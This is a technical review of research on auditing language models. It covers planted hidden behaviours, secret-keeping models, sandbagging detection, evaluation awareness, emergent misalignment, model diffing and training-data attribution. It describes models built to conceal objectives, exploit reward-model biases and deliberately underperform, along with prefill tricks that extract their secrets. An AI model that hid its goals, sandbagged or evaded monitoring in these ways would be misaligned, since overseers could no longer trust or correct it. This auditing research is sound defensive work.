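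The SAE contained useful evidence, but the auditor could have got better evidence without looking at the model's internals. Activation oracles led to the right answer in 14 of 16 runs, and prefilling and text completion with a second model each did so in 15, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few runs. This model was also one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues used while developing their tools, so these figures may somewhat overstate how well all the tools work.

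Another model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everybody else. An agent that can only chat with the model rarely finds this, because it has no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools help. In user sampling, the model has to write the user's side of a conversation, and it often invents users who say they work at Anthropic. The agent notices this, presents itself as a researcher from various companies, and compares the responses. User sampling with a second model succeeds in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations, both with weaker resistance to confession.

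The white-box methods probably failed because general prompts never trigger the behaviour. If no prompt mentions an Anthropic researcher, the model is unlikely to compute anything about Anthropic researchers, and a tool that reads activations will find nothing relevant. White-box methods still need the right input, and user sampling worked here because it made the model generate that input itself.

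### Why useful evidence may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by giving each tool's output to a language model that judged whether it pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent often underuses its tools. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never used it. An agent with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the expanded version reliably reveals. With prefilling, the agent often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway, so the prefill was unlikely to reveal anything new.

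Tools can also distract the agent from approaches that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries spent their questions on ideas from Petri, such as whether the model tries to preserve itself. Petri helped the agent identify the model that defers to users even when they are wrong, raising its successes from 17 of 64 runs to 41. But successes on the model that cares strongly about animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Honesty steering was worse because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated these false confessions.

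Finally, the investigator has to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. On the model that hardcodes test answers, one SAE latent was labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". This is an obvious clue to a reader who already knows the answer, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. The agent also misread black-box evidence. One model becomes increasingly peppy as a conversation goes on, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent took it for sycophancy.

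A researcher who knows the planted behaviour can nearly always find a latent that seems to reveal it, and someone reading an interpretability paper that shows only that latent can't tell how many irrelevant ones surrounded it. But some of the gap may come from using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator. It is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to need less help with their tools.

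In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues also found a fault they had not planted. They had a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for odd behaviour other than the planted kind. In about 20% of them, the model under test continued past the end of its answer and wrote an imaginary reply from the user. The researchers needed only the outputs to find this fault, but they needed the training data to find its cause, which was that some of the target responses were mistakenly user messages. In the worst affected model, the fault appeared in 66.3% of responses on a targeted test, and retraining on corrected data reduced this to 0.6%. The researchers then repeated all their experiments on the corrected models.

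### Getting a model to reveal a secret

The search is easier when the auditor knows what kind of information a model is hiding. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they have it. The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. The second follows an encoded instruction in the prompt without revealing what it says. The third uses the user's gender when answering personal questions, but denies having this information if the user asks directly.

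The auditor is a small language model that knows which type of secret to look for. It sees one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of one tool, then guesses the secret. When the prompts asked directly for the secret, the best tools were prefilling and user sampling, as in AuditBench. Prefilling the answer with words like "My secret is" was often enough. Both tools succeeded over 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Nearly every tool failed at first on the secret word. Training had strongly suppressed that English word, and prefilling worked notably better when combined with asking for the word in another language.

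The white-box tools, mainly SAEs and the logit lens, also improved the auditor's guesses in most settings, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest this is because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, in which case the activations may not contain it. On ordinary prompts, where the model needs the secret to answer well, the white-box tools gave a clearer signal.

Two precautions in this study are worth copying. First, Cywiński and colleagues applied the same white-box tools to the original model, before it had learned any secret. Those outputs were mostly useless or misleading, so the gains on the trained models came from the secret and not from giving the auditor more text. The exception was the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. Second, the researchers corrected a flaw in an earlier draft, where they had trained two of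 the models almost entirely on material related to the secret. This biased the activations so strongly that white-box tools seemed unrealistically effective, and they fixed it by mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat. When white-box tools succeed on a narrowly trained test model, it is worth checking whether the researchers took a similar precaution.

Another limitation applies to all the tools because the auditor saw only one exchange. A capable investigator with a longer conversation might have guessed many of these secrets without any special tool. The model with the secret word "gold", for example, gives hints meant to help the user guess it.

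### Activation oracles

SAE labels and logit lens outputs are lists of fragments that somebody has to interpret. An activation oracle replaces them with answers to questions. Karvonen and colleagues make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains the number of a layer, a row of placeholder tokens and an ordinary question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add one activation from the model under study at each placeholder:

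h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the activation to be explained, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 20), then h has length 5 and dividing v by its length gives (0, 1), so h′ = (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The rescaling gives v the same length as h, whatever its original length.

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the activations come from a conversation in which the assistant has instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about those instructions. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text. In the third, it predicts the words just before or after the ones the activations came from, which requires no labels. Training takes about 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model. An oracle trained on the original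 model can then read activations from fine-tuned copies without further training.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on the secret-keeping models. An oracle was right about the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method, and right about the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The earlier methods used pipelines of up to four steps, whereas the oracle needed one question. The researchers wrote two versions of the question for each task and kept the better one. The oracles also matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three tasks. The exception appears to be the encoded instruction, where 59% is well below the over 90% that Cywiński and colleagues got from prefilling.

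These scores are hard to interpret because an activation contains a lot of information about the text around it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle could reconstruct that text and answer from it, as someone reading the transcript would. A high score would then not be evidence of hidden knowledge in the model. Researchers can rule this out by asking about something that isn't in the text.

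For one such test, Karvonen and colleagues invented 100 people, each with a favourite food, sport, drink and so on, and fine-tuned models on their biographies. The prompt was only "My name is" followed by a name, and the oracle had to say, for instance, what that person's favourite food was. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a model with no oracle training, and the oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. So the oracles extract some knowledge that the prompt doesn't contain. But the open models gave the right answer over 80% of the time when the researchers asked them directly, so asking a model is far better unless it is concealing something.

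Oracles are also poorly calibrated. They weren't trained to express uncertainty, so they usually give a confident answer even when the activation doesn't settle the question. An auditor who asks "Does the model have a secret loyalty?" may get a plausible yes based on the question rather than the activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes several improvements, including using activations from more than one layer and training on text the model itself wrote, but expects the largest gains to come from a better training task that needs no labels.

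### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder avoids leading questions because nobody asks it anything. It only has to describe an activation well enough for a second copy of the model to rebuild it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure the quality of the reconstruction as

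FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and h̄ is the average activation. FVE stands for fraction of variance explained. It is 0 if the rebuilt activation is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if it is perfect. Both copies first train on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gets the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, and the FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions therefore leave out at least a fifth of the variance.

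This objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

False claims are a bigger problem. For a text about Korean history, one description included a historical source that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than names or quotations, and a claim that recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. The researchers based both rules on claims they could check against the text. Auditors care about claims about what the model was computing, which can't be checked this way.

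The main auditing test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had built for an earlier hidden-objective exercise. The model had learned to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. One such flaw is a preference for recipes that include chocolate. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of the model's odd habits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder and an SAE on general text that contained none of the documents describing these flaws.

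Agents could find the cause using only conversation and the autoencoder. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations, and found phrases like "known reward model biases". The SAE did not reliably help, with or without access to the training data. It had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

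This is the strongest result so far for a white-box tool on this task, because the agent had no training data to search and the crucial idea didn't appear in the model's answers. One weakness is that the autoencoder started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained traces of the documents, although an auditor with access to the model's weights could also start from a copy. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model. The choice of layer mattered, since the output of an autoencoder two thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models. The autoencoder contributed the explanation for the habits, but didn't significantly increase the number of individual habits that the agents found. It's also unclear from this experiment whether the best method on AuditBench, in which a second model writes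 prompts in bulk, would have found the same cause.

Another use is to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, even when it doesn't say so. Such a model may behave better than usual, which makes the test misleading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and flagged the response if the description for any of them mentioned a test. This flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model had never mentioned being tested. It also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the share of flagged responses fell or stayed the same on all 11, as expected if the descriptions were detecting real suspicion.

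The measure is still rough. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it flagged fewer responses than the model's written reasoning did, because 50 random tokens can easily miss a short remark in a long answer. Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test would take fewer resources. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the model might work this out only when asked, and that a deceptive model could lie. These are good reasons to want another method, but only a direct comparison could show how much the autoencoder adds. The autoencoders did not improve predictions in the CHIVE tests, which gives some reason to doubt that it adds much.

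The compute required limits all of these uses. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Describing every token becomes impractical once a transcript is longer than about 10,000 tokens, so the auditor has to choose which tokens to describe.

### When outputs give too little away

Prompting did best on AuditBench and on two of the three kinds of secret, but it can fail badly when a model's outputs look normal. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, one team built five models, some of which sandbagged (deliberately underperformed on tests), and another team tried to identify the sandbaggers using ten methods. Reading transcripts and prompting for admissions had very little success, because the sandbagging models closely imitated weaker ones. Linear probes were more promising but too fragile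 to rely on, since the first team could cause false alarms by giving models unrelated odd habits. Retraining on a single correct example restored full performance in every case, but it also improved some harmless models, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

The main disagreement about the value of these tools is over whether such cases will become more common. Senthooran Rajamanoharan of Google DeepMind took a middle position in a 2025 exchange with Marks. He found that black-box methods often explain well enough why a model does something, but he thought it plausible that this would stop being true, so he still considers interpretability worth pursuing.

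Some evidence now suggests that black-box monitoring is getting harder. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, an auditor who reads only the text will miss more of it.

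This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. The team investigates why models misbehaved in real incidents, where the answer often depends on what the model was computing when it acted. Anthropic also already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

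## Finding what changed between two versions of a model

Suppose a company updates its chatbot to make it better at maths. The new version passes the usual tests, but users complain that it has changed in some way they can't describe. Tests measure only what somebody thought to measure, so they can easily miss an unplanned change. Researchers call the search for such changes model diffing. Unlike the auditor in AuditBench, the investigator has an older version to compare with, and so can ignore everything the two versions have in common.

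### Comparing what the two versions write

The simplest approach is to give both versions the same prompts and compare their answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues test two ways of doing this. Both start with one answer from each version to the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

One procedure uses only language models and a clustering program:

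1. A language model reads each pair and lists the differences, such as "Model A is more verbose".
2. The program hides the model names, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" count as the same kind of difference, and groups the differences by similarity of meaning.
3. The language model summarises each group as a hypothesis that somebody could check against new answers.
4. The program restores the names and assigns the behaviour to whichever version has it in most of the group's differences. If that version accounts for less than 65% of them, it discards the group.

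The other procedure uses a reader model's SAE, as Jiang and colleagues did, to find latents that are active in more of one version's answers than the other's. A language model then relabels these latents and combines them into hypotheses. Kempf and colleagues show the reader model the prompt as well as the answer, because the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the user asked about helping a friend or hurting one. Both procedures are black-box, since neither uses the internals of the versions being compared.

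### Frequency and accuracy

A hypothesis might describe an accident of the first 1,000 prompts, so Kempf and colleagues test each one on 500 new ones. A language model acts as judge. It sees the hypothesis and two answers in random order, and decides which answer fits the hypothesis better or that neither does. It doesn't know which version the hypothesis names. This gives two numbers:

frequency = (pairs where the judge picks an answer) / (all pairs)

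accuracy = (pairs where the judge picks the version that the hypothesis names) / (pairs where the judge picks an answer)

One of their test models is a copy of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. For the hypothesis that this model gives "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice, the judge picked an answer in 17 of the 500 pairs (a frequency of 3.4%) and chose the fine-tuned model's answer all 17 times (an accuracy of 100%). Choosing at random between the two answers in those 17 pairs would give this result about once in 131,000 attempts.

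The two numbers are more useful apart than together. Combining them into the share of pairs where the hypothesis is right minus the share where it is wrong gives

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

which is 0.034 for the harmful-advice hypothesis. A hypothesis that applied to every pair and was right 51.7% of the time would also score 0.034, even though 51.7% on 500 pairs is no better than guessing. A developer needs to hear about the rare but reliable difference and can ignore the other one.

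### What the two procedures found

Here are some of the hypotheses about the fine-tuned Qwen model.

| The fine-tuned model... | Found by | Frequency | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 3.4% | 100% |
| gives much shorter answers | Language model | 82.6% | 94.2% |
| makes false or unsupported claims | Language model | 39.1% | 71.3% |
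| gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, often as a simplified or overconfident solution | SAE | 17.2% | 96.5% |
| uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful or unethical actions | SAE | 9.0% | 91.1% |

Both procedures found the planted behaviour. The SAE's broader description applied to five times as many pairs with little loss of accuracy, but the SAE also produced the odd hypothesis about connecting words. Only the language model detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

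Kempf and colleagues also compared two real releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a stable version and a later preview. Both procedures detected that the preview uses more tables. The language model's output described this as using tables to organize information, while the SAE's output listed more pipe and hyphen characters, which form tables in Markdown. A count confirmed that tables rose from 0.7% of the stable version's answers to 13.9% of the preview's. Equations also rose, from 5.2% to 11.1%, but only the SAE's output mentioned mathematical notation directly.

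Overall, the two procedures had similar frequency and accuracy. Both averaged more than 87% accuracy on the test models. Accuracy was lower on Gemini, at 63% for the language model's hypotheses and 72% for the SAE's, probably because the differences between real releases are subtler than planted ones. The clearest difference was that the language model's hypotheses are usually about behaviours, while the SAE's are often about tokens. For most developers the language model is the better first choice, because its output is easier to act on and it doesn't require a reader model with an SAE.

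### A change that neither procedure found

The third comparison used a copy of Gemma 2 9B that responds as if the user is female, one of the secret-keeping models that Cywiński and colleagues built. Neither procedure detected this behavior. Both correctly identified that the fine-tuned model gives shorter and more repetitive answers, but this is only a side effect of the training.

Kempf and colleagues then looked for the reason. The assumption appears when somebody asks the model "What should I wear to a wedding?", but few WildChat prompts are like that. Another language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 prompts as likely to bring it out. The researchers sampled 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts from both versions, and judges found the assumption in fewer than 7% of either version's answers, with no significant difference between the two. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts gave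 the same result. The judges were also inconsistent. Two answers advised modest dress in Morocco, "especially for women", and the same judge counted only one of them as assuming a female user.

Summarising a model's answers can't reveal a difference that hardly appears in them. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, but they didn't test this. Better prompts might also have revealed it. In Cywiński and colleagues' own tests, prefilling and user sampling usually did, although the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for. The failure is therefore evidence against relying on everyday prompts, but only weak evidence that black-box methods can't find such a change.

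### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

White-box diffing looks for changes that may not show up in the answers. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they compute

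δ_j = average over texts of (h_j after fine-tuning − h_j before)

where h_j is the activation at the middle layer. Averaging removes whatever is specific to one text. If the differences on three texts are (0.5, 1, 0), (0.5, −1, 0.3) and (0.5, 0, −0.3), their average is (0.5, 0, 0), which is the shift that fine-tuning causes regardless of the text.

The researchers' method, the Activation Difference Lens, translates δ into words in two main ways. Patchscope inserts δ into a prompt built around repeated words, and the model's next-word predictions show which words it associates with δ. Steering adds δ to the activations while the fine-tuned model answers unrelated questions. One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee".

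An investigator agent based on GPT-5 reads this material, sends a few prompts to both versions, and describes what the fine-tuning was for. A grader that has the correct answer scores this description from 1 to 5, where 2 usually means that the agent got the general subject right. These are the results on 33 test models.

| What the agent gets | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
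| Activation differences and 5 queries | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences, no queries | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers to 20 prompts and 50 queries | 39% | 1% |

The gap is large even though the black-box agent had ten times as many queries. It did well only on models that hide a secret word, because their responses make the guessing game obvious.

The black-box baseline was still fairly weak. The agent could only chat, and could not prefill responses or use a second model to write prompts in bulk. Twenty of the 33 models had learned false facts from invented documents, and AuditBench suggests that text completion would work well on such models. The activation method also ran both versions on 10,000 texts, while the black-box agent saw answers to at most 70 prompts. A fairer baseline would also include the outputs on those 10,000 texts.

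### A rival that reads only output scores

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a method close to that competitor. At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score (a logit) for how likely it is to come next. Diff Mining subtracts the old version's scores from the new version's, keeps the tokens whose scores rose most, and counts how often each token is kept across many ordinary texts. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may raise the score of "cake" in a text about something else, even if it never writes the word there.

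Kocher and colleagues used the same type of agent and grading as the earlier study, and Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and Robert West worked on both. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens and led to better descriptions at every mixture of training data they tried. Much of the earlier advantage over prompting therefore seems to come from comparing the two versions in fine detail on a lot of text, which requires the full list of scores but not activations. Developers have that list, but outsiders often don't. Kempf and colleagues tried a related method using only the 20 most likely tokens at each position and found little except formatting differences.

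A more recent comparison also used a weak black-box baseline. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reran the agent test on three models trained on bad advice. The average scores were 3.55 for the Activation Difference Lens, 3.18 for an activation oracle, 2.67 for a natural language autoencoder and 1.80 for a black-box agent with five queries. On the model trained on risky financial advice, the black-box agent scored 1.93. Five queries were probably too few, because both of Kempf and colleagues' procedures found harmful advice in a model of the same kind from 1,000 everyday prompts, which should be enough for a 2 on this scale.

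Another white-box approach is the crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for both models, so that a latent used by only one of them is a candidate difference. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that standard training favours latents that help reconstruct both models' activations, and so tends to miss those used by only one. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports an improved version that roughly matches the Activation Difference Lens, another white-box method, without needing an agent to question the model.

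All the output and activation comparisons work only if the change leaves some trace when the model runs on ordinary text. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) found in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that comparing the weights directly can work without one.

### OpenAI's persona latents

Sometimes developers can see that a new version is worse but don't understand why. If they fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, it may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, investigated it in OpenAI's GPT-4o, using an SAE with 2.1 million latents:

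1. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, and recorded how active each latent was.
2. They ranked the latents by how much their average activity had risen and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered with each of these, to see whether adding it made the original model misbehave and subtracting it made the fine-tuned model behave better.
4. They read the texts that most activate the ten latents with the strongest effects.

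The strongest latent, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" latent, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. The proposed explanation is that the model learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice makes it imitate them more, including their other habits, because they would give such advice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar latents in four open-weight models. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that the latents whose activity fell most were related to helpful assistants.

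This is a better explanation than a list of changed behaviours, because steering tests whether the latents cause the misbehaviour. But the study did not compare the SAE with a tuned black-box method for finding the explanation, and some of the evidence was visible without the SAE. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. A reader could have formed the same hypothesis from that text, but not tested it by steering the latents.

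The most promising result for debugging is a possible early warning. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions. The toxic persona latent became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were incorrect, while the score on the 44 prompts was still 0%. The score rose above zero only at 25% incorrect examples for health advice and 75% for code. But the researchers had picked this latent because they already knew which behaviour it was linked to. The 44 fixed prompts are also a limited baseline, and more prompts, or more targeted ones, might also have given an earlier warning.

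They also ranked the latents by running both versions on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. A developer who didn't know about the misalignment could therefore have found them, but would have had to recognize their importance among about a hundred others.

A large rise in activity doesn't mean that a latent causes the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore rank latents by an estimate of their effect on a particular answer:

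δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here d is the latent's direction, a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on the answer. The loss is lower when the answer is more likely. If the activation along a latent's direction is 3 units above average and g·d is −0.2, the latent scores 0.6. If the activation is 10 units above average but the latent doesn't affect the answer, g·d is 0 and the latent scores 0. The researchers subtract the score for a good answer from the score for a bad answer to the same prompt, and average the differences over many such pairs.

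When Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the top 100 latents from each ranking by steering, more of those ranked by this measure changed the misbehaviour than of those ranked by difference in activity. The method also needs only the faulty model, so it works without an earlier version to compare with. They expect differences in activity to be even less informative after broader fine-tuning, which changes many things at once.

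### Is narrow fine-tuning too easy a test?

Nearly all the white-box successes above involve models fine-tuned on a single subject, whereas a real update usually covers many. Minder and colleagues suspected that this made their task too easy. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by shifting its activations slightly toward baking, whatever the text. To test this, they removed the shift from the fine-tuned models' activations. The models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the shift is a form of overfitting.

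Adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data weakened the signal considerably, even with only one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average score no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. Ordinary chat training, which is much closer to a real update, left little or no detectable trace. The 91% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on a new release of a commercial chatbot.

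But mixing in other data doesn't always make a test model realistic. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in unrelated data made the habit harder to find in two cases, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four. Building the habit into the model's normal training usually made it harder to find than adding it afterwards. In AuditBench, too, the value of white-box tools depended on how a model had acquired its behaviour.

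Narrow training can also put white-box tools at a disadvantage. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models with a method that does less damage to their general abilities. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that damage to the models may explain some of the logit lens's poor results in Pando.

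The best evidence so far on ordinary updates is the Gemini comparison, where black-box methods found changes that Google had not documented. But these were mostly in formatting and style, and the comparison included no white-box method. A developer worried about a particular kind of change, such as worse medical advice, should add prompts on that subject before concluding that nothing has changed.

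## Tracing a behaviour to the training data

Once developers can describe a behaviour, they can search for the training examples that caused it, which researchers call training data attribution. If they find those examples, they can delete or correct them and retrain, as the AuditBench team did with its stray user messages.

The best way to check whether suspected training examples cause a behaviour is to remove them, retrain the model, and see whether the behaviour goes away. Retraining a large model is expensive, so many studies instead plant examples that cause a behaviour and count how many of them each method finds.

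### A habit traced by counting words

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that needed no access to activations. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. When the problem got worse with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that responses using the "Nerdy" personality, a setting users could select, made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

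OpenAI then compared the model's outputs from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a reward signal scores the model's attempts at a task. For the same task, it compared attempts with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the attempts with these words. The habit had also spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI found many examples containing the same words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, so it had probably been training new models on older models' outputs that contained them.

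Keyword search worked here because the fault was the use of a particular word. Somebody still had to read the matches, since mentions of raccoons and pigeons turned out to be part of the habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anybody found the cause, so it had the habit too.

Many faults have no such telltale word. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that some models reject true facts when a question has a particular format. It traced failures like this to batches of training data in which format and content happened to be correlated.

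### Searching by words, by meaning and by gradient

The standard keyword method, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Semantic search uses a separate network, called an embedding model, to turn each text into a vector. It then ranks documents by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the query's, so it can match "physician" with "doctor".

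*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, contrasts searches for exact or nearly exact copies, which can cover trillions of tokens, with gradient-based attribution, which can find influential examples that the model never copies. Gradient-based methods score a training document d against a query q, the answer that needs explaining:

score(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(d)

L is the loss, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the model's weights. If the two gradients point the same way, training on d also makes the answer in q more likely. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves. It is far too large to compute for a language model, so many methods approximate it, and the simplest leave it out. With gradients of (2, −1) for the query and (1, −3) for the document, the score without H is 2 + 3 = 5. For a document with gradient (1, 2), it is 0. This is a white-box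 method, but it doesn't require interpreting anything inside the model.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) tested such methods on models fine-tuned on invented facts, such as a made-up function always returning the same value. The test questions were phrased differently from the training documents, but they shared distinctive words with the right documents, such as the function's name, so BM25 did well throughout. Comparing activations from the final layer did badly throughout. A gradient method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each had 50. When the researchers added irrelevant documents phrased like the questions, TRAK found almost none of the right ones.

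Part of this failure comes from the usual loss, which multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A token at 98% counts 1/25 as much as one at 50%, other things being equal. If the model has learned a fact well, the tokens that state it get very little weight. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and scored each document only by its ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test with 50 documents per fact and misleading phrasing, these changes raised the share of right documents found by the simplest gradient method from 1% to 100%.

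Keyword search does not always beat gradient-based methods. In *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, these methods beat both BM25 and activation similarity at tracing facts. The paper explains the opposite result in earlier tests as an effect of shared wording. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) also reports a gradient-based method that beats BM25 and embedding search at tracing factual statements.

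The choice of method matters a lot when developers want to explain a tendency rather than a fact, as they often do. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods, which used gradients, activations, text embeddings or shared words, on five tasks. Methods that used different kinds of information agreed little about which examples mattered, and how much they agreed depended on the task. A developer who switches from embedding search to activations will therefore read a rather different set of documents. Because the study measured agreement, it can't show which set contains the cause.

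### The hidden-objective auditing game

The best-known test of semantic search for debugging comes from a game that Anthropic ran in 2025. Four human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective, and three of them found it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how Anthropic built the model:

1. It trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as the preference for recipes that contain chocolate.
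2. It trained the model to exploit these biases, so that the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.
3. It trained the model to conceal that it was doing this to please reward models.

Semantic search suits this game well because the explanation for the chocolate in the recipes is written in the training data, even though the model won't give it. A search for chocolate in recipes should lead to a text about reward models, and from there to the other biases. It would be much harder to find a fault that the model learned from thousands of slightly bad examples, none of which mentions the fault.

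Marks, who worked on the game, took the good results of semantic search as a sign that interpretability in general is needed less often. Problems such as poor reconstruction of activations are specific to SAEs, but even a better interpretability tool would have to compete with semantic search, which is easy to run.

This inference is sound when the developers have the data and the data describe the fault, but it doesn't apply to an outside auditor with no data to search. Marks also attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to discovering problems nobody anticipated, and most of it to cases where no available data isolate the problem.

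#### The automated rerun

Human teams can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic gave the game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It often stuck to an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

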